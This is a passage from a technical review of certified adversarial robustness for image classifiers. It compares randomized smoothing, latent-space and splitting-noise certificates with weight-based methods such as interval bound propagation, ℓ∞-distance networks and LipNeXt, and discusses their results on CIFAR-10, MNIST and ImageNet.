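The paper also gives a valid method that stays within this limit. The method sets $\sigma$ according to an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images, so that $\sigma$ changes by only about 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it certified more than a constant $\sigma$ did at the lower noise levels and generally less at the highest. Ordinary accuracy did not change significantly. In Lyu and colleagues' background test, the method's accuracy at $\sigma=1$ fell from 44.6% without a background to 10.4% with the largest one,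 probably because a larger background increases the distances and therefore the noise.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids the limit by choosing $\sigma$ from a few values and certifying that the choice stays constant near the image. A first smoothed network chooses the level, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the usual procedure certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. A second network then classifies the image under the chosen noise and gets its own certified radius. The smaller radius is valid for the whole system, with the allowed failure probability split between the two certificates. Despite its name, the method does not divide images in two.

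The Neyman-Pearson argument would also work here, because the original and attacked images always receive the same noise within the certified distance. The negative theorem applies only to pairs of images with different noise. The paper, however, credits its flexibility to replacing the Neyman-Pearson argument with a proof based on how fast the class probabilities can change.

This method lets one system certify reasonably well over a range of radii. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, it certified 34.2% of images, compared with 28.5% for the best earlier method with adjustable noise. It is less useful to someone who needs one particular radius, because the best fixed $\sigma$ certified 38.2% at 0.75. At 1.75, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this method certified 8.8% and the best fixed $\sigma$ certified 7.3%, although only this method used a specially tuned classifier. On ImageNet,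 the better of two fixed values of $\sigma$ certified more images than this method at every radius tested.

The certificate is an ℓ2 ball, and its radius cannot exceed what the largest available $\sigma$ allows. Choosing the noise level for each image therefore does not remove the factor of $\sqrt d$.

### What a latent radius means in pixels

Modern image models first convert a picture into a few hundred or thousand numbers, its latent representation, and one could try to certify the classifier there. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes an encoder already trained to resist attacks and adds layers that produce 128 numbers. These layers are trained so that each class forms a cloud close to a Gaussian. A simple classifier picks the class whose cloud fits the point best, and a formula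 gives the distance $r$ that the latent point can move before the label changes, without sampling noisy copies.

A latent radius $r$ doesn't measure robustness by itself, because doubling every latent coordinate doubles $r$ without making the classifier more robust. Converting $r$ to a pixel radius requires a Lipschitz bound $L$ on the encoder, so that changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1 moves the latent point by at most $L$. The certified pixel radius is then $r/L$ in ℓ2 and $r/(L\sqrt d)$ in ℓ∞, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, not the 128 latent dimensions.

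Compressing the image therefore does not remove the factor of $\sqrt d$. A small enough bound on the effect of ℓ∞ changes would avoid the factor, but queries alone cannot prove such a bound. The same is true of the Lipschitz bounds on a classifier's scores.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues report certified accuracies of 78.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 40.5% at a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, with an ordinary accuracy of 90.1%. On ImageNet they report 31.1% at a radius of 2. The three ℓ2 radii would convert to ℓ∞ radii of 2.3/255, 4.6/255 and 1.3/255.

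However, they estimate $L$ with CLEVER, which samples gradients near the image and extrapolates to the largest. The true maximum may be higher, which would make the radius too large. The figures are therefore estimates of robustness and are not directly comparable to smoothing certificates, whose failure probability is known.

The paper also proves that if the latent distribution differs from an exact Gaussian mixture by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\kappa$, certified accuracy falls by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. Guaranteeing a loss below two percentage points would require $\kappa$ below 0.0008, which would be very hard to verify in 128 dimensions. This difficulty matters little for the reported results, because the formula for $r$ holds for any distribution and the uncertainty lies in the value of $L$.

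### Splitting noise and exact certificates

Most of these methods add noise to numbers, but *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) hides small changes by rounding. For each pixel value, the method draws a split point $s_i$ uniformly between 0 and $2\lambda$, where $\lambda\ge0.5$. A split point below 1 divides the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the method replaces the value with the midpoint of its piece. A value of 0.3 becomes 0.2 if the split point is 0.4, and 0.6 if the split point is 0.2. If the split point is above 1, the value becomes 0.5 and all information about it is lost.

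Changing 0.3 to 0.33 makes no difference unless the split point falls between them, which has probability $0.03/(2\lambda)$. Adding up these probabilities over all the pixel values gives

$$\Pr[\text{the rounded image changes}]\le\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

No class probability can change by more than this, so the label stays the same under every perturbation with ℓ1 norm smaller than $\lambda(p_A-p_B)$. With two labels, this radius matches the formula for uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

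The probabilities add up in this way even if the split points depend on each other, so a single random number can determine all of them, for example by adding a fixed offset for each pixel and wrapping around at $2\lambda$. For an 8-bit image, only $510\lambda$ different outcomes matter. The user can run the network on all of them and calculate every class probability exactly, so the certificate has no failure probability and no sampling limit. With $\lambda=1$, this takes 510 runs instead of 100,000.

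Ordinary uniform noise does not allow this shortcut. Shifting every pixel by the same random number would leave the differences between pixels unchanged, and a classifier could react to a tiny change in any of them.

Levine and Feizi report substantially larger ℓ1 certificates than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attribute the gain to exact probabilities and to a base classifier that is more accurate under this noise. A follow-up, *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022), includes a deterministic certificate for ℓ0, the number of pixels an attacker changes. Its most demanding version on ImageNet took 100 runs and 0.13 seconds per image. The ℓ0 certificate does not help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every pixel.

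The splitting certificate gives a poor result for ℓ∞ because an ℓ∞ change of $\epsilon$ can have an ℓ1 size of $\epsilon d$, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is $\lambda(p_A-p_B)/d$. Certifying a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require $\lambda$ to be at least 96 even with perfect accuracy, and the noise would then replace each pixel value with 0.5 about 99.5% of the time.

Using the same split point for every pixel can do much better on images with very few shades. Suppose an image is black and white and $\lambda=0.5$. An ℓ∞ change of $\epsilon$ can affect the rounded image only if the split point lies within $\epsilon$ of 0 or 1, which has probability $2\epsilon$. If the base classifier is right for every split point, the label is therefore safe for any $\epsilon$ below 0.25, in any dimension. But each additional shade creates another range of split points that the attacker can exploit. Even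 MNIST's handwritten digits have grey edges, and a photograph contains so many shades that almost every split point is within 8/255 of one of them.

A better form of rounding could not extend the dimension-free ℓ1 result to ℓ∞ for all images, because the theorem of Yang and colleagues does not assume that the user adds noise. The theorem would still allow an exact certificate whose radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, and such a certificate would avoid the sampling limit. But the only deterministic smoothing method in the survey by Li and colleagues is for ℓ1. Levine and Feizi mention one for ℓ2, but its computation grows exponentially with the dimension. Its designers make it practical by smoothing only a low-dimensional layer inside the network and using the weights to bound the effect of the layers before it.

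## Do certificates computed from the network's weights do better?

A smoothing certificate treats the base classifier as unknown, so it has to allow for a decision boundary that faces a corner of the ℓ∞ cube. Access to the network's weights makes it possible to check whether the boundary lies there. The impossibility theorems do not apply to proofs that use the weights, and neither does the sampling limit, since these proofs need no random samples. On CIFAR-10, weight-based methods certify many more images than smoothing at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 but slightly fewer at 2/255, and on ImageNet they are well behind smoothing.

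### Interval bound propagation

The simplest weight-based method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. If an attacker can change every input number by up to $\epsilon$, each number lies in an interval of half-width $\epsilon$ around its original value. IBP works through the network layer by layer and computes an interval that must contain each neuron's value. For a neuron with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$, whose inputs have intervals with midpoints $m_i$ and half-widths $r_i$, the new interval has

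$$\text{midpoint } b+\sum_i w_i m_i,\qquad \text{half-width } \sum_i |w_i|\,r_i.$$

Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so IBP does the same to both ends of the interval. At the last layer, IBP computes an interval for the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score. If the lower end of every interval is positive, no allowed attack can change the label.

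For example, take a network with two inputs, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.2$, and two neurons, $h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The network returns A if $h_1+h_2-0.9$ is positive. The table shows what happens with $\epsilon=0.1$.

| Quantity | At the input | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
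| $h_1$ | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| $h_1+h_2-0.9$ | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The label is safe, but IBP cannot certify it. The lowest value of $h_1$ requires a low $x_2$ and the lowest value of $h_2$ requires a high $x_2$, so the two cannot occur together. IBP does not account for this because it stores only a separate interval for each neuron. It certifies this input only for $\epsilon$ below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

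IBP suits ℓ∞ because the allowed changes form a box, which is what a list of intervals describes. In the first layer, each neuron's interval is exact, with half-width $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so IBP finds the true ℓ∞ margin of every linear classifier. For the classifier that uses only one pixel value, it certifies the full margin of 0.5 in any dimension, whereas the converted smoothing radius for a CIFAR-10 image was 0.009. Under ℓ2 the advantage disappears, because the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius $r$ has corners at a distance of $r\sqrt d$ from its center.

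### Training a network that IBP can certify

In a deep network, the errors compound from layer to layer until the intervals are too wide to prove anything. But how wide they get depends on how the network computes its output. A single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(2x_1)$, could replace the two neurons in the example without changing any result near this input, and IBP would then certify the full 0.15. Certified training searches for weights of this kind by computing the IBP bounds for the training images at each step and adjusting the weights to raise the lowest margin those bounds allow.

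In their survey, Li and colleagues show how much training affects certification. They gave each of about 17 weight-based methods up to 60 seconds per image to certify 100 CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of up to 8/255. The largest network had about 200,000 neurons. After adversarial training, it classified 66% of clean images and 41% of attacked images correctly, but no method could certify a single image. After certified training, the same architecture classified only 46% of clean images and 31% of attacked images correctly, but IBP certified 28%.

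In practice, training with bounds tighter than IBP produces worse networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to IBP's smoothness, which makes it easier to optimise. Current methods therefore train with IBP and certify the finished network with a more precise method.

This second method usually relies on branch-and-bound. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative within the allowed box, the ReLU is linear there. If the input can have either sign, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, computes bounds for each and splits again if necessary. With $n$ such neurons there can be $2^n$ cases, so the verifier stops without an answer if it reaches a time limit, which was ten minutes per image in De Palma's tests.

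Most recent methods also train partly on adversarial examples, because training on IBP bounds alone lowers accuracy too much. De Palma's training loss is a weighted average of the margin under an actual attack and the lower bound from IBP, with the IBP bound weighted at only 1% for a radius of 2/255 but 50% for 8/255. The larger IBP weight helps explain why accuracy is so much lower at 8/255.

### Networks built for ℓ∞

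Another approach is to build the network so that its scores cannot change quickly. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) replaces the usual weighted sum in each neuron with an ℓ∞ distance:

$$u(x)=\max_i|x_i-w_i|+b.$$

If each input coordinate changes by at most $\epsilon$, each difference $|x_i-w_i|$ changes by at most $\epsilon$, and so does the largest difference. The output of every first-layer neuron therefore changes by at most $\epsilon$. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the network's scores change by at most $\epsilon$, regardless of its depth.

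The attacker can lower the top score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise the runner-up by at most $\epsilon$, so the label is safe as long as $\epsilon$ is less than half the gap between them. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.42, the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.04, or about 10/255. The calculation takes one run of the network and does not depend on the input dimension. A user who knows that a model has this architecture could certify an input with a single query if the model returns its scores. This is possible because the architecture limits how much the scores can change per unit of ℓ∞ distance, and queries alone cannot establish such a limit.

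The construction works only for ℓ∞. If each neuron computed an ℓ2 distance instead, an attack of ℓ2 length $\delta$ could change every neuron's output in a layer by up to $\delta$. With 1,000 neurons, the input to the next layer could move by about $32\delta$ in ℓ2 length.

Such networks can in principle represent very robust classifiers. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) cites a proof that a large enough one can approximate any function that changes no faster than its input in ℓ∞. One such function is the distance from an image to the nearest training image of a given class. CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are far enough apart for a classifier based on these distances to certify all of them at a radius of more than three times 8/255. However, this classifier would memorise the training images and is not guaranteed to label new photographs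 correctly.

Distance networks are also hard to train. Each neuron's output depends on only one of its inputs at a time, the one that differs most from its corresponding weight, so the gradient provides little information about the other weights. On the survey's leaderboard, better training raised their certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 from 35.4% to 40.1%.

### Comparison with smoothing on CIFAR-10

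When the leaderboard closed in August 2022, the top two methods at 2/255 used smoothing, with certified accuracies of 68.2% and 63.8%. The best weight-based method reached 60.5%. At 8/255, all five listed methods were weight-based, with certified accuracies from 33.1% to 40.1%. Smoothing reached 25.4% at that radius in the survey's own tests, and 32% with the mixed-norm noise from 2020.

The order changes because a larger radius affects the two kinds of method differently. Smoothing needs four times as much noise to certify 8/255 as to certify 2/255, and networks are much less accurate under the added noise. Certified training also loses more accuracy at larger radii, but nothing in it grows with $\sqrt d$.

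The difference is much larger on MNIST. At the usual perturbation radius of 0.3, the leading weight-based method certified 93.2% of images, while smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 2.2.

Two papers from 2026 improve certified training by adding a teacher, a second network trained only to resist attacks. Such teachers are accurate but almost impossible to certify. De Palma trains the certifiable network, the student, to produce internal features similar to the teacher's. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead train the student on attacked images to match the class probabilities the teacher gives the clean ones. The table shows their comparison, which uses separate networks for the two radii. SortNet is a later architecture than the distance network, and its scores also cannot change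 faster than the input does in ℓ∞.

| Method | Accuracy, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Accuracy, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP training alone | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| De Palma | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by nearly five points since 2022, but it is still below what smoothing reached in 2019, using a classifier that was also more accurate on clean images. At 8/255, it has barely improved. SortNet, from 2022, is still the best in this table, and the newest ReLU networks are less than one point ahead of plain IBP training. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, and notes that additional generated training images can raise SortNet's certified accuracy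 further.

At 8/255, the main problem is now the accuracy lost in making a network certifiable, rather than the proofs. The network from Melis and colleagues was 36.7% accurate under attack, and the verifier certified 35.8%, so a perfect proof could add less than one point. The network's teacher was right on 73.6% of clean images and 42.0% of attacked ones, but the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten test images in 1,000 seconds each. Making the network certifiable lowered accuracy by 20 points on clean images and five points under attack.

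Certifying these networks takes about as long as certifying by smoothing. De Palma's timings work out to roughly 11 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at 2/255 and one second at 8/255, compared with 15 seconds for Certify on an older graphics card. Deployment takes much less computation because the certificate applies to the network itself, so each prediction needs one run instead of a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

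### How much depends on the random seed

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same architecture and data can end up with different certified accuracies. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. Their ordinary accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points. But the share of images that could be certified at $\epsilon=0.007$, out of 100 tried per network, averaged 54% with a standard deviation of 29 points. On photographs of the Martian surface, the standard deviation reached 12 points.

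Le and Cao compare this spread with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. All the improvements were below ten points, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are likely unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because their networks had only ordinary training, which does not aim to make networks certifiable. How well the verifier worked on each network was therefore largely a matter of chance.

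Certified training seems to remove most of this variation. De Palma trained each CIFAR-10 network six times and reports mean certified accuracies of 64.4% ± 0.2 points at 2/255 and 35.1% ± 0.5 points at 8/255 (95% confidence intervals). Weight-based methods outperform smoothing at 8/255 by far more than 0.5 points.

Small differences between the leading methods may be due to chance. De Palma's use of a teacher raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at 2/255, which is clearly more than chance, but the gain at 8/255 was only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Melis and colleagues' 0.3-point lead over De Palma at 8/255 is also too small to mean much. De Palma also followed the field's usual practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images, which probably makes the published figures slightly too high.

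### ImageNet

Weight-based methods have mostly been used on small images and small networks. De Palma's networks and those of Melis and colleagues have seven layers. The largest dataset in either paper is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes. At a radius of 1/255, De Palma's network certified 14.1% of these images and classified 28.6% correctly without an attack. SortNet certified 9.5% and IBP training alone 6.1%, so SortNet's advantage on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 does not carry over. Training took about four days on one graphics card, and certification took about twelve days.

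By 2022, smoothing had certified 38.2% of *full-size* ImageNet photographs at the same ℓ∞ radius, even though the conversion to ℓ∞ shrinks the certified radius more for larger images. The comparison is not entirely fair, because shrinking photographs removes detail and the smoothed network was much larger. But it shows that avoiding the factor of $\sqrt d$ is not enough if the network must lose most of its accuracy to become certifiable. Smoothing is no longer the only method that can certify full-size ImageNet photographs under ℓ2, but no weight-based method designed for ℓ∞ appears to have done so yet.

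The ℓ2 results come from much larger networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a weight-based method to two billion parameters. It builds the network mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its ℓ2 length, so the scores cannot change faster than the input in ℓ2. As with distance networks, one run gives both the label and a certified radius. On ImageNet, one version certified 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, with an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. Another, trained for a radius of 1, certified 22.4% with an accuracy of 41.0%. The previous best weight-based result at that radius was 14.2%. In tests on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy kept rising, from 22.9% to 30.0%, as the network became wider.

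Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, because a small share of its certificates may be false. Weight-based proofs avoid this risk but can still be wrong. Le and Cao mention a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were wrong.

LipNeXt does not solve the ℓ∞ problem, because its certificate is an ℓ2 ball. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255. Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% of images at that radius by smoothing. A certificate computed from the weights avoids the factor of $\sqrt d$ only if its proof directly limits the effect of ℓ∞ changes. LipNeXt's layers cannot provide such a limit, because an orthogonal matrix preserves ℓ2 length but can increase the largest coordinate. In the one-billion-parameter version, which has 4,096 channels,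 a single matrix could increase it by a factor of up to 64.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that BRONet, a smaller network of the same kind, had a certified accuracy of 42.5% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255 was 68.8%, so the converted certificate may miss as many as 26 percentage points of robust accuracy. But the network itself was fragile at 8/255, where attacks reduced its accuracy to 21.0%. Networks trained with IBP for that radius had a certified accuracy of about 35%.
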